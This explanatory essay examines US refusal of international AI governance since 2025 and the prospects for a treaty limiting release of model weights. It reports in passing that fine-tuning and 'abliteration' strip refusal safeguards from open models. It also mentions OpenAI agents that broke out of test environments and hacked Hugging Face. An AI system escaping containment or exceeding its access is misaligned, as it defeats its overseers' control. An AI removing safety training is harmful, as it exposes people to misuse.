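# United States rejection of binding international AI governance since 2025, and whether it could join a treaty limiting the release of model weights

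## Binding agreements, open weights and the US position before 2025

International AI governance consists of the treaties, declarations and institutions through which governments try to agree on how states and companies should build and use artificial intelligence. Most of the leading AI developers are in the United States, so an agreement without it would miss most of what it was meant to cover. Since February 2025 the US government has declined to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit, argued against a governing role for the United Nations, and said that it totally rejects "global governance of AI", the phrase US officials use for control of AI policy by international bodies. Over the same period it has encouraged developers to publish models for anyone to download, and it has agreed with China on an AI dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. (Since September 2026 the Trump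 administration has called all artificial intelligence "Super Intelligence", or SI, so the term in its documents does not mean machines cleverer than people.) A treaty restricting the publication of powerful models would conflict with both its diplomacy and its domestic policy. Whether any US administration could join one depends on what the treaty would require and who in Washington has the authority to approve it.

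The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, directed by Michael Kratsios, advises the president and often speaks for the administration on AI abroad. The State Department negotiates with other governments and decides, for US purposes, whether a text is legally binding. The president may ratify one class of agreement, the Article II treaty, only if two thirds of the senators present consent. The UN General Assembly gives each of its 193 members a vote but can only make recommendations on subjects like AI. The fifteen-member Security Council can make decisions that bind every UN member, but the United States can veto them.

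### What makes an agreement binding

A binding agreement is an agreement between states that creates obligations under international law. A political commitment is a declaration, pledge or code that states endorse without becoming legally bound by it. Governments use the same titles for both, so the State Department distinguishes them by whether the parties intended to be bound. *Coordination, Reporting and Publication of International Agreements* (2023), a federal regulation, requires a binding agreement to have at least two parties, which must be states, state agencies or intergovernmental organisations, and which must intend to be legally bound under international law. The agreement must also concern a significant matter and be specific enough for someone to tell whether a party has complied. A promise to "help develop a more viable world economic system" is the regulation's example of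 wording that is too vague. Intent matters more than precision, however, so Articles 55 and 56 of the UN Charter are binding even though they are about as general as that promise.

The title "memorandum of understanding" does little to settle whether a document is a binding agreement. In June 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union signed a memorandum of understanding in Geneva that set up the "hotline", a direct link between the two governments for emergencies. Each side undertook to deliver the other leader's messages promptly to its own head of government. The State Department published the text as *Direct communications link, memorandum of understanding* (1963) in its Treaties and Other International Acts Series, where it prints international agreements, and recorded that it entered into force on the day it was signed. When the two governments added fax machines to the link in 1984,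 the diplomatic note in the U.S. Department of State's *Agreement Between The United States of America and The Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* counted the 1963 memorandum among the understandings that together "shall constitute an agreement".

On 17 June 2026 the United States signed another memorandum of understanding, the Islamabad Memorandum with Iran. The State Department reported it to Congress as a non-binding instrument, according to the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026). The report also lists a multilateral "Political Understanding" on the military use of AI as non-binding.

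Binding and non-binding agreements differ in what happens when a state breaks them. A State Department memorandum, *International Documents of a Non-Legally Binding Character*, quotes the department's explanation of side declarations to START, the treaty that cut US and Soviet nuclear arsenals. According to that explanation, a legal undertaking gives the other party a right to enforce it under international law, while a political one has no rules on compliance, amendment or withdrawal. A state can withdraw from a political undertaking without legal penalty, and other states can respond to a breach only by political means. For example, Greece tried to bring Turkey before the International Court of Justice on the basis of a joint communiqué in which the two prime ministers had said the court should settle their dispute over the Aegean. In 1978 the judges held that the communiqué did not give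 them jurisdiction.

Political commitments still matter. The standard example is the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, which President Ford and other national leaders signed without intending it to be law. Later that year, Secretary of State Henry Kissinger told senators that certain US assurances to Israel were not binding but "engage the good faith of the United States" as long as the circumstances behind them last. A government may well refuse to sign a nonbinding text because it expects others to hold it to the terms.

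The United States can enter a binding agreement through an Article II treaty or an executive agreement. The president makes an executive agreement without the Senate vote a treaty requires, on the authority of a statute, an earlier treaty or the president's own constitutional powers. For political commitments, the State Department cites only the president's power to represent the country in foreign affairs. The Congressional Research Service points out that, on either route, the United States signs many agreements well before they bind it, and that some never do. A binding agreement may still achieve little without verification, the means by which one party checks another's compliance.

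### Model weights and why release is final

A stored AI model is mostly a very long list of numbers, called weights. During training, the developer's software repeatedly compares the model's predictions of what comes next in a text with what actually does, and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. Anyone who has the finished weights can run the model without the training data or the developer's consent, and for far less than it cost to train. Many leading US developers keep the weights of their best models on their own servers and sell access through an API, which lets customers send requests and receive answers. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) distinguishes open-weight models from fully open-source software, since a developer may publish weights and little else, and from API access, which leaves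 the user dependent on a provider.

That independence also makes a weight release irreversible. A company that catches an API customer writing malware can close the account, add a filter or retire the model. Once it has published the weights, it can take down its own copy, but all the others will keep working. In 2023, Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers only. Within about a week someone had put them on a file-sharing network, and takedown requests did not remove them from circulation. Copies can now spread to more places. Gomes reports that Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models, hosted more than two million public models by 2025, and free tools now run compressed versions of such models on home computers, where no provider can see what people do with them.

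Users can change the weights as well as copy them. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but a little further training, known as fine-tuning, can undo this. In one experiment that Gomes cites, ten hostile examples and less than $0.20 in fees were enough; the UK's AI Security Institute found in 2025 that it took a few dozen examples and a few minutes. Gomes opposes restrictions on open weights, and notes that the ten-example attack worked on a closed model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, through OpenAI's own API. That is a fair point about fine-tuning, but weaker evidence that the two cases are alike, because OpenAI can monitor or shut down its fine-tuning service and nobody can do that to a file on a stranger's computer. A limit on weight release therefore has to take effect before publication, on models that the public has not yet seen.

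Such a limit also needs a line between the models it covers and the rest, or it would catch student projects. A compute threshold draws the line at a number of calculations used in training. Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, meaning single steps of arithmetic. European Commission guidelines from July 2025 use a hundredth of that, 10^23, as a sign that a model is general-purpose in the first place. A common rule of thumb puts the total at six operations for each weight and each token (a word or fragment of a word) in the training text:

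training compute ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of tokens

Training a model with 70 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens of text takes about 6.3 × 10^24 operations, a little under the EU's threshold. Training one with 405 billion weights on the same text takes about 3.6 × 10^25, well over it.

This measure is attractive because a developer knows the figure before training starts, and an outsider can estimate it from the number of chips and how long they ran. But training compute is only loosely related to danger. Smaller models improve from year to year without crossing the threshold, and fine-tuning that removes safeguards uses almost no compute, a gap in the European rules that Gomes describes at length.

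A capability threshold is a level of measured ability above which a rule applies. For example, the rule might apply to a model that gives a novice real help towards a biological weapon, or one that can break into a well-defended network unaided. Such a threshold is much closer to what people fear, but it is hard to measure, because testers need a trained model and find only the abilities they manage to draw out of it. Two governments could agree on the threshold and still disagree about whether a given model had crossed it.

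### What the United States had joined by January 2025

The Bletchley Declaration, issued at a summit hosted by Britain in November 2023, was the first international text on the risks of the most capable models. The United States, China, 26 other countries and the European Union endorsed it. They agreed that such models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and promised to work together to understand the risk. At the follow-up summit in Seoul in May 2024, the United States joined a leaders' declaration on safe and inclusive AI and a broader ministerial statement. The ministers went further than the Bletchley Declaration and spoke of identifying thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be severe without safeguards. One example was the ability to help with chemical or biological weapons. The United States therefore endorsed the idea of a capability threshold in 2024, at least politically.

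Between the two summits, in March 2024, the United States sponsored the General Assembly's first resolution devoted to AI. More than 120 countries co-sponsored it, and the Assembly adopted it without a vote. The resolution called for "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI systems and for helping poorer countries use them. The United States was at the time using the United Nations to spread its own approach to AI.

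All of these were political commitments. None obliged the United States or any company to do anything as a matter of law.

The United States helped draft the Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence. It is an observer at the Council of Europe, a 46-member human rights organisation separate from the European Union. Deputy Secretary of State Richard Verma signed the convention in Vilnius on 5 September 2024, the day it opened for signature. The U.S. Department of State (2024) presented it as a shared baseline for "rights-respecting AI activities by governments" and said the United States had long supported its principles, such as accountability, privacy and non-discrimination.

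The convention is legally binding, but it requires less than its name may suggest. Under the published text (Council of Europe, 2024), each party must apply the rules to public authorities and to private firms acting for them. For other private activity, a party must declare whether it will apply the same rules or take "other appropriate measures". The convention does not cover defence or most research on systems that are not yet available for use, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. Any party may leave on roughly three months' notice. The convention does not restrict the release of model weights, so a government could ratify it and continue to promote open models.

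The convention does not yet bind the United States or anyone else. It enters into force about three months after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe member states, have ratified it. The European Union ratified it on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026), but because the EU is not a member state, it counts towards the five ratifications and not the three required from member states. In late October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* listed 21 signatories, of which only the EU had ratified.

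A government can renounce its signature on a treaty by notifying the depositary that it does not intend to join, as George W. Bush's administration did in 2002 with the founding statute of the International Criminal Court. This ends a signatory's modest duty to avoid defeating the treaty's purpose in the meantime. The Dutch Treaty Database lists no US renunciation or declaration of any kind for the AI convention, and the Council of Europe includes the United States in its list of signatories. These records are good evidence that the signature stands, though a notice could exist without appearing in either.

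In January 2026 President Trump ordered withdrawal from 66 international organisations in the memorandum *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026), published in the Federal Register. The list includes the Council of Europe's Venice Commission, which advises on constitutional law, but not the Council's AI convention. The omission does not imply approval, because the review behind the memorandum covered treaties to which the United States is already a party, and it has only signed this one. The president also said he was still considering further findings. So far the United States has signed the convention but has neither ratified it nor publicly disowned it.

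Most of what Washington has turned down since 2025 was not legally binding. The Paris declaration was a summit statement, like those from Bletchley and Seoul. The UN Scientific Panel, a body of 40 experts, assesses evidence, and the UN Global Dialogue is a yearly meeting for discussion. The General Assembly created both by consensus in August 2025, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. Neither can give orders to a US company or the US government. The United States may never accept a binding agreement, but these refusals do not by themselves show that, because a government can refuse to endorse a statement as easily over its wording or forum as over a dislike of obligation.

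## The refusal to sign the Paris declaration and the Vance speech

The first of these refusals came at the AI Action Summit, which France and India chaired in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. The summit followed those at Bletchley and Seoul but had a wider agenda. The Council of the European Union's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence* (2025), a note for EU countries' ambassadors, lists the summit's five topics: AI in the public interest, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance.

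According to the note, the European Commission discussed drafts of the summit declaration with officials from EU countries on 14, 21 and 31 January, and submitted the final version on 4 February. Donald Trump took office on 20 January, so his officials had about two weeks to change a draft already circulating.

### What the declaration contained

The Élysée, the French president's office, published the declaration as the *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025). The signatories' priorities were to spread access to AI so as to narrow the gap between rich and poor countries, and to keep the technology open, transparent, ethical and safe. They also wanted innovation without a few firms dominating the market, good effects on jobs, AI that was sustainable for people and the planet, and closer international cooperation on governance.

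Few of the measures that followed required anything of signatories. A group of founding members had already launched a platform to support AI projects in the public interest. The signatories welcomed an observatory on AI's energy use, run with the International Energy Agency, and recognised a need for better knowledge of AI's effects on work. The closest they came to an undertaking was to reaffirm a commitment to start the UN Global Dialogue and the UN Scientific Panel. The General Assembly had first made that commitment in its Global Digital Compact of September 2024, with the Biden administration's support.

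The declaration said less about safety than its predecessors. It praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits and noted the voluntary commitments companies had made there, but it left out the Seoul ministers' idea of a capability threshold. It was favourable but vague about open models. Its opening paragraph referred to solutions "focusing on open AI models", subject to each country's own rules. A government could have signed the declaration and still let its companies publish the weights of every model they trained.

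The Commission had told EU governments in November 2024 that any summit statement would be a non-binding instrument, the EU's term for a political commitment. Business Standard counted 58 countries, the European Union and the African Union as signatories. China, India, Japan, Canada and Ukraine signed, but the United States and the United Kingdom did not.

### Which passages Washington disliked

The US government gave no public reason at the time for refusing to sign. Vice President JD Vance spoke on the second day of the summit and did not mention the declaration. Any account of the US objections therefore relies on unnamed sources or on inference from the administration's other policies.

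People close to the talks told reporters that Washington was uneasy about the declaration's language on multilateral cooperation. If they were right, the most likely sources of concern were the priority on international governance and the paragraph endorsing the two UN bodies. The administration later officially opposed a governing role for the United Nations, which gives this account some support.

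The wording of the declaration's title may also explain the refusal. On his first day in office, Trump ordered an end to federal diversity, equity and inclusion programmes and began the US withdrawal from the Paris climate agreement. Three weeks later, his officials were considering a declaration that had "inclusive" and "sustainable" in its title and included gender equality among its concerns. That gave them a plausible reason not to sign, but no US official is on record as saying that the wording decided the matter.

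A less noticed sentence in the declaration may also have contributed to the refusal. In it, signatories promised to keep addressing AI's risks to "information integrity", usually meaning the risk that false or manipulated content will spread. Vance attacked this kind of policy in his speech, describing it as governments deciding which opinions adults may read. The sentence clashes more directly with his speech than any other passage in the declaration.

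### The Vance speech

The speech was Vance's first abroad as vice president. He promised that American AI would remain the world's standard, that the administration would resist excessive regulation, and that AI would stay free of ideological bias and create jobs for American workers (Roll Call, *Remarks*, 2025).

Vance began by saying that he was there to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety, which had been the title of the conference "a couple of years ago". He said that meetings about new technology tended to be too cautious and that AI called for the opposite. Later he said that the AI future would be won by building power stations and chip factories, not by "hand-wringing about safety". Near the end, he added that this did not mean dropping all concerns about safety, but that the focus should be on opportunity.

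Vance argued that regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". He attributed the United States' lead in AI to the freedom it had given developers to experiment and invest. He cited an estimate that the world would spend about $700 billion on AI in 2028, over half of it in the United States. He said the administration was drafting an action plan that would avoid an overly precautionary approach, and that other countries were welcome to copy it.

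Vance then turned to Europe. CBS News' *Vance warns EU against AI overregulation at summit in Paris* quotes his complaint that some foreign governments were considering "tightening the screws" on US technology companies with business abroad, which America "cannot and will not accept". He named two EU laws, the Digital Services Act and the General Data Protection Regulation. The first sets rules for how online platforms deal with illegal content and, for the largest, with wider risks such as disinformation. The second governs the use of personal data, and Vance said the cost of complying had led some smaller firms to block European users. Neither is specifically an AI law. Both are EU legislation rather than treaties, and they apply to American companies because those companies have customers in Europe, though Vance called them "onerous international rules".

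Vance was also suspicious of the motives of companies that ask for regulation. Large companies can afford the lawyers, audits and paperwork that safety rules require more easily than start-ups can. He said that when a large incumbent asks for safety rules, governments should ask whether the rules would benefit the public or the incumbent. He also said his administration would ensure that large and small developers could compete on equal terms.

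Vance also criticized ideological bias in AI, recalling image generators that had depicted George Washington as black and American soldiers of the First World War as women. He described these as examples of businesses and governments using AI to promote a social agenda. He promised that American systems would never restrict citizens' right to free speech.

Vance was harshest about authoritarian states. Grabien's *VP Vance at the AI Action Summit in Paris* records him saying that adversaries had used AI "to rewrite history, surveil users and censor speech", and that some regimes had stolen the technology to strengthen their armed forces and intelligence services. He said the United States would protect its AI and chips from theft and misuse, and would work with allies to extend those protections. He warned other governments against buying cheap, subsidised equipment from such regimes, such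 as surveillance cameras and 5G networks. He was almost certainly referring to China, which he did not name and whose vice premier, Zhang Guoqing, was attending the summit.

This part of the speech fits awkwardly with the rest. Vance wanted allies to join the United States in keeping powerful AI away from its adversaries. That is an international restriction on technology, even if he would not have called it regulation. Published weights make this aim harder to achieve than his others, but he did not discuss the problem. He praised "openness and collaboration" in general terms and spoke up for start-ups and graduate students, but said nothing for or against releasing model weights. The administration formally backed open-weight models five months later.

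He did not say that the United States would refuse treaties on AI either. His only general remark on international rules, quoted in NBC News' *Vance warns against 'tightening the screws' on AI in rebuff of Europe*, was that the world needed "international regulatory regimes" that foster AI instead of strangling it. Taken literally, that is a demand for better international rules. But he may have meant only that other countries should regulate lightly, since his next sentence urged Europeans to be more optimistic.

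Commentators interpreted the speech differently. GZERO Media's *JD Vance preaches innovation above all* (2025) described Vance as placing innovation above both regulation and international accords. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank that admired the speech, interpreted it more narrowly in *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, as a rejection of European-style precautionary regulation. The transcript supports R Street's reading better, because almost every rule Vance criticised was European. GZERO Media's reading depends more on the setting, a summit whose declaration the US government then declined to sign.

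### Why Britain also declined

The United Kingdom refused to sign the same declaration on the same day, and it did give reasons. A government spokesperson said Britain agreed with much of it but felt it lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not adequately address the harder questions about national security. The spokesperson added that Britain had signed other agreements at the summit, on sustainability and cybersecurity.

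Britain objected that the passages on governance were too vague, which is almost the opposite of the United States' objection, since it is said to have disliked their being there at all. Britain was also willing to sign something on sustainability, so the mention of sustainability cannot have been its obstacle. A redraft that satisfied Britain might well have been harder for the United States to accept.

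Some observers did not believe the official explanation and suspected that Keir Starmer's government, then trying to stay on good terms with Trump, did not want to be seen disagreeing with him. When asked whether Britain was following the American lead, the prime minister's spokesperson claimed not to know the US position. The suspicion is reasonable, and both motives could have contributed. But the stated concern about national security fits the government's decision, within days, to rename its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and give it more work on crime and national security.

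Since then Britain has moved towards international commitments. EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026) reports that Andy Burnham, now prime minister, wants to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to propose a "Manchester Compact", with provisions on human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks. His plans show that a country can turn down the Paris declaration and, less than two years later, seek an international agreement of its own, though they are limited evidence of what Starmer's government was thinking in February 2025. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) supports the attempt but warns that it will need both the United States and China.

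### The Paris Call of November 2026

On 9 November 2026, President Emmanuel Macron gathered about fifty leaders, executives and researchers, most of them by video, to agree on a second Paris text. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) covers the most capable models and their dangers, including cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and loss of control over the systems. Its subject is closer to Bletchley's than to that of the previous year's declaration, and it does not use the words "inclusive" or "sustainable".

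The full version is in the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). It has three main commitments:

- Governments, researchers and developers will build a common framework for evaluating advanced models and managing their risks, and will publish the results that are not sensitive in a standard format.
- They will comply with safety standards that national authorities have set or recognised, under those authorities' oversight and with independent evaluation. Developers will disclose their models' abilities and known risks, and will have a means of shutting models down.
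- They will share information about serious incidents and warning signs, and consider whether they need a new mechanism for doing so. Governments will offer confidential channels to whistleblowers.

The Call is a cautious political commitment. Developers promise to support outside evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, reported that the French safety group CeSIA thought it was too weak, and noted that the signers had not agreed on shared limits on risk. Without such limits, a company can publish alarming evaluation results for a model and still release the model without breaking its commitment.

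Unlike the 2025 declaration, the Call deals with the main danger of open weights. Developers acknowledge the risk that users will remove a model's safeguards, "including abliteration", which means finding the pattern of activity inside a model that accompanies refusals and editing the weights so that the model can no longer produce it. They say this risk needs attention, but that any response should preserve the benefits of open-weight development for research, innovation and safety. Companies that publish weights, such as Mistral AI, could sign that without changing their plans. The promise about shutdown has a similar gap, because it covers only operations "within their control", which excludes copies of a published model.

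The list of signers changed within a day. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six states (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies, and describes the statement as open to new endorsements. The Dutch version, dated 10 November, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, and omits the Japanese company Sakana AI, leaving nine companies. Britain's place on the list is a little uncertain because the UK Prime Minister's Office's *PM call with President Macron of France* (2026) describes Burnham's part in the meeting and his support for international AI standards but doesn't mention a signature.

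The wording also differs between versions. In the Canadian text, participants agree that results are urgently needed in transparency, incident reporting and risk management. The French and Dutch texts add "verification" to that list, though none of the three specifies who would verify what.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed, but the US government did not, even though Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussion. Stanciuc also reported that Google, Meta and China did not sign. In February 2025, by contrast, China signed the declaration that the US refused.

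### This text, or any commitment

The simplest explanation for the US refusal to sign in February 2025 is that the new administration disliked this particular declaration. It had little time to amend the draft, which contained several phrases that conflicted with orders the president had just signed. Vance also left room in his speech for some kind of international rules. A year later, the United States endorsed the declaration of the next summit, in New Delhi, so it did not oppose every international statement on AI.

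On the other reading, the United States was rejecting international commitments on AI as such, and the declaration's wording was incidental. The best evidence for this is how little the declaration demanded. It was friendly to open models and most US allies supported it, so a government with only minor complaints might have signed and published a reservation. The Paris Call is some further evidence. By November 2026, France had a text that omitted the language on inclusion and sustainability and had national authorities oversee the standards, and the United States still did not sign. But its refusal is hard to interpret without a stated reason, and the Call also cites the UN Security Council among the foundations of its work.

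New Delhi is strong evidence against the broad reading, at least for political commitments. The narrow reading also has a weakness, because it treats the refusal as a dispute over wording, while Vance's complaints were more about authority. He objected to foreign governments making rules for American companies, and the passages that Washington reportedly disliked would have given other countries and the United Nations more of a say. A treaty on weight release would raise that objection much more strongly if an international body decided which models a US company could publish, and less if each government applied an agreed limit to its own developers. The United States did not face that choice in Paris, because neither text would have limited the release of any model.

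## US objections to United Nations AI bodies

No US official explained the refusal in Paris, but several have stated their objections at the United Nations. The US position hardened quickly. In August 2025 the United States let the General Assembly create two AI bodies without a vote. Thirteen months later, President Trump told the Assembly that he rejected any "globalist scheme" to control the technology. Neither body has any control over AI, so much of the dispute is about what they might become.

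### What the panel and the dialogue may do

The idea came from the High-Level Advisory Body on AI, a group of experts appointed by Secretary-General António Guterres. In September 2024, the group recommended a scientific panel similar to those that assess climate change and atomic radiation, according to *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. The group also proposed a regular policy dialogue that would draw on the panel's expertise and work towards a multilateral framework for AI. The Global Digital Compact promised both, and Spain and Costa Rica then led the negotiations over the details.

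Under the August 2025 resolution, the 40 members of the UN Scientific Panel serve as individuals, not as government representatives. The Secretary-General proposes them and the General Assembly appoints them. They review existing research and write one summary report a year, which must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", and they can add shorter briefs on particular subjects. They cannot inspect a laboratory, set a standard, demand data from a company or order it to change anything. In September 2026 the panel published a brief on the OpenAI agents that had broken out of their test environments in July and hacked Hugging Face, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), a commentary from New York University.

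The UN Global Dialogue brings together governments, companies and other interested groups. It met in Geneva in July 2026 and will meet again in 2027. Its subjects include safe development, the lack of AI skills and equipment in poorer countries, the economic effects of AI, and ways to make national rules compatible. The United Nations says the Dialogue is for discussion and "consensus-building", with the aim of strengthening global AI governance. Even a conclusion backed by every government at the meeting would be a political commitment.

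Neither body can bind a state, because the Assembly can only make recommendations on AI and cannot give them a power it lacks. The resolution also limits both bodies to non-military uses of AI.

Other governments also wanted limits on the new bodies. Iraq spoke for the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of more than 130 developing countries, and stressed sovereignty, equity and transparency. Denmark, speaking for the European Union, cared more about the panel's scientific independence. CSIS described the compromise between them as a "minimum common denominator".

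### How the US position hardened

The Assembly adopted the AI resolution by consensus on 26 August 2025, which means that no delegation asked for a vote. The UN's account of the meeting mentions no US objection to the resolution. Delegations often let through texts they do not much like, so this is weak evidence of US support. But the United States could have asked for a vote if it saw the panel as a threat, and it was willing to vote alone. At the same meeting, it demanded a vote on a routine text about cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics. The US delegate complained that the text duplicated UN work, and the United States cast the only vote against it, with 114 in favour and 19 abstentions.

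Four weeks later, on 24 September, South Korea's president, Lee Jae-myung, chaired a Security Council debate on AI and international security. Some speakers asked for much more than the Assembly had just created. According to the UN's automatic transcript, *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, Guterres called for "coherent global regulatory frameworks" covering AI systems from design to decommissioning. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who leads the International AI Safety Report, supported international red lines and said agreements would need new verification technology because countries may not trust one another.

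China's representative, Ma Zhaoxu, backed a central role for the United Nations and welcomed both new bodies. He also condemned "high fences around a small yard", a reference to US export controls on advanced technology. CSIS argues that China sees UN-based governance as a way to weaken US leadership and win influence among developing countries. It also argues that rules made by international consensus would dilute US influence.

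*UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that Michael Kratsios, speaking for the United States, totally rejected all efforts by international bodies "to assert centralized control and global governance of AI". According to CSIS, he dismissed concern with existential risk, social equity and climate "catastrophism" as an "ideological fixation". He proposed that other countries instead build "sovereign AI ecosystems" on secure American infrastructure. The next day, the United Nations launched the Global Dialogue in New York. Microsoft and Meta took part, but the US government stayed away.

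CSIS took the speech as opposition to every multilateral initiative on AI governance, including voluntary ones. But Kratsios objected more narrowly to international bodies asserting control, an objection that would not obviously cover a rule that governments negotiated with each other and enforced at home. The US absence from the launch supports CSIS's broader interpretation, since a discussion meeting asserts no control, but the US endorsement of the New Delhi declaration five months later counts against it.

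The administration had already given some reasons in its AI Action Plan of July 2025. The plan said that many international efforts promoted "burdensome regulations" and cultural agendas at odds with American values, and that China's influence over them was growing. It made countering that influence in international bodies a policy goal. Although the United States could pursue that goal by taking a leading part in those bodies, CSIS concluded from Kratsios's speech that Washington preferred to reduce their role.

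In February 2026 the Assembly voted 117 to 2 to appoint the 40 people Guterres had proposed for the panel. Only the United States and Paraguay voted against, while Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. US allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China. The US delegate objected to the panel itself more than to its members. She called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate and said that AI governance was not for the United Nations to dictate.

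This vote is better evidence of the US position than the Security Council speech. The panel could only write reports, and its powers had not changed since August, when the United States let the resolution pass. If Washington objected only to international control, it had little reason to vote against a list of scientists. The vote is better explained by a view that the United Nations is the wrong place to deal with AI, even in an advisory role.

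### The proposals of September 2026

The Center on International Cooperation reports that AI came up in 128 of the 194 statements in the UN General Assembly's general debate in September 2026. Four years earlier, five delegations had mentioned it. The 2026 debate followed the July break-in at Hugging Face and a recent call by some heads of US AI companies for a coordinated slowdown.

On 21 September, the day before the debate opened, twenty countries called for a global oversight body for AI. Hallas (2026) reports in *Twenty-nation coalition calls for global oversight body on AI* that Germany and Canada joined the call but the United States did not, and compares the idea to one that Anthropic had proposed. The call was only a political commitment, but a body with real oversight powers would go well beyond a panel that summarises research and a meeting that discusses it.

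Trump answered this kind of proposal the next day. Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026) quotes him as totally rejecting any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI. He said he would not stifle something that would be "bigger than the industrial revolution". Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026) also quotes him as saying, "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in". He objected to foreigners supervising AI, but said that the United States would itself watch it closely through the Department of Justice and would lead in AI safely and responsibly.

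Earlier that day Guterres had asked the leading AI countries to share information about new safety risks and proposed a multilateral framework for managing them. President Macron said that countries should be able to audit the models they used and should not depend on a handful of private companies. Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, called for regulating both AI and large technology companies. Trump's phrasing lumps all of these together as one scheme, but sharing information about accidents requires far less of a government than accepting an international regulator.

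### Kratsios and the companies in the Security Council

On 23 September France, which held the UN Security Council's presidency that month, brought ministers together for the Council's first meeting on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. France argued that AI was making dangerous expertise in hacking, biology and chemistry easier to obtain, which brought the subject within the Council's responsibility for peace and security. This matters legally because the Council is the only UN organ that could impose a rule on every member. The French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, also urged countries to write common rules within the UN framework and set up a global governance mechanism, according to *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026), a report for China's state news agency.

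Kratsios replied that rapid progress at the frontier was no reason to pause. He also warned that international dialogue on AI, in the Council or elsewhere, "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". This was a little softer than his speech the year before, since he accepted that governments would talk about AI and objected to where the talks might lead.

The worry about drift has some basis. The 2024 report that proposed the dialogue expected it to work towards a governance framework, and Guterres has said much the same since. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that he told the Council on 24 November that governments must use the panel and the dialogue to build cooperation. He wanted common baselines for the most advanced systems, common methods for evaluating and verifying risks, and eventually a risk framework with "credible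 and independent oversight". Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026) reports that he wanted countries to develop the framework within a year. So Kratsios was right that some supporters of the two bodies hope to build on them. But a framework could be anything from a voluntary code to a treaty, and it could not bind the United States without US consent.

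Four outside speakers addressed the September meeting, three of them heads of American companies. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, asked for common standards for measuring what models can do and how risky they are. He also wanted fast, accurate reporting of AI incidents, and secure channels for governments, operators of critical infrastructure and technical experts to warn each other of new threats.

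Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, suggested three areas for cooperation:

- narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons;
- evaluation and verification systems that would let states assess the most advanced models and check that others were keeping their commitments;
- common standards for testing models for misuse and loss of control, with a system for notifying other countries of serious incidents.

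The third company head, Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, agreed that the world needed stronger standards for disclosing incidents, and suggested requiring companies to share complete records of their agents' actions. But he thought the greatest danger was an imbalance of AI power between a few companies or countries and everyone else. His remedy included wider use of open-source tools, so he would be unlikely to support a treaty restricting weight release. Bengio, by then co-chair of the UN Scientific Panel, asked for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared way of reporting them.

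ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026) described these appeals as at odds with Trump's speech. They are in tone, but how far they differ in substance depends on the proposal. Incident reporting needs no global authority, and the United States has agreed to a channel for it with China. A ban on using AI to make biological weapons would mostly apply an existing prohibition to a new tool. Amodei's verification system is harder to reconcile with the US position, because American companies would probably have to open their best models to some foreign scrutiny. ABC News also noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had both released new models in the week since they first called for a slower pace. The releases make the companies less credible about their own restraint, but they don't weaken the case for common tests.

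China again took the opposite side from Washington. Its ambassador, Fu Cong, called for solidarity and for giving development and security equal weight, and The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026) summed up the Chinese position as a call for shared global governance. Russia's position was less predictable, and was closer to that of the United States than to that of France on who should make the rules. Its representative said that people must keep control of AI, but that each state should decide on its own controls, and that any dialogue should be between governments and proceed by consensus.

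### The Second Committee vote

Two months later Russia put forward a resolution on AI governance, and the United States voted against it in the Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic questions and includes every UN member. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports that the committee approved the draft by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions. Its figures come from a UN press release of 25 November, "Second Committee Approves 13 Resolutions, amid Divisions over AI Governance, International Trade". The Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026), published while it was still 24 November in New York, gives 42 abstentions.

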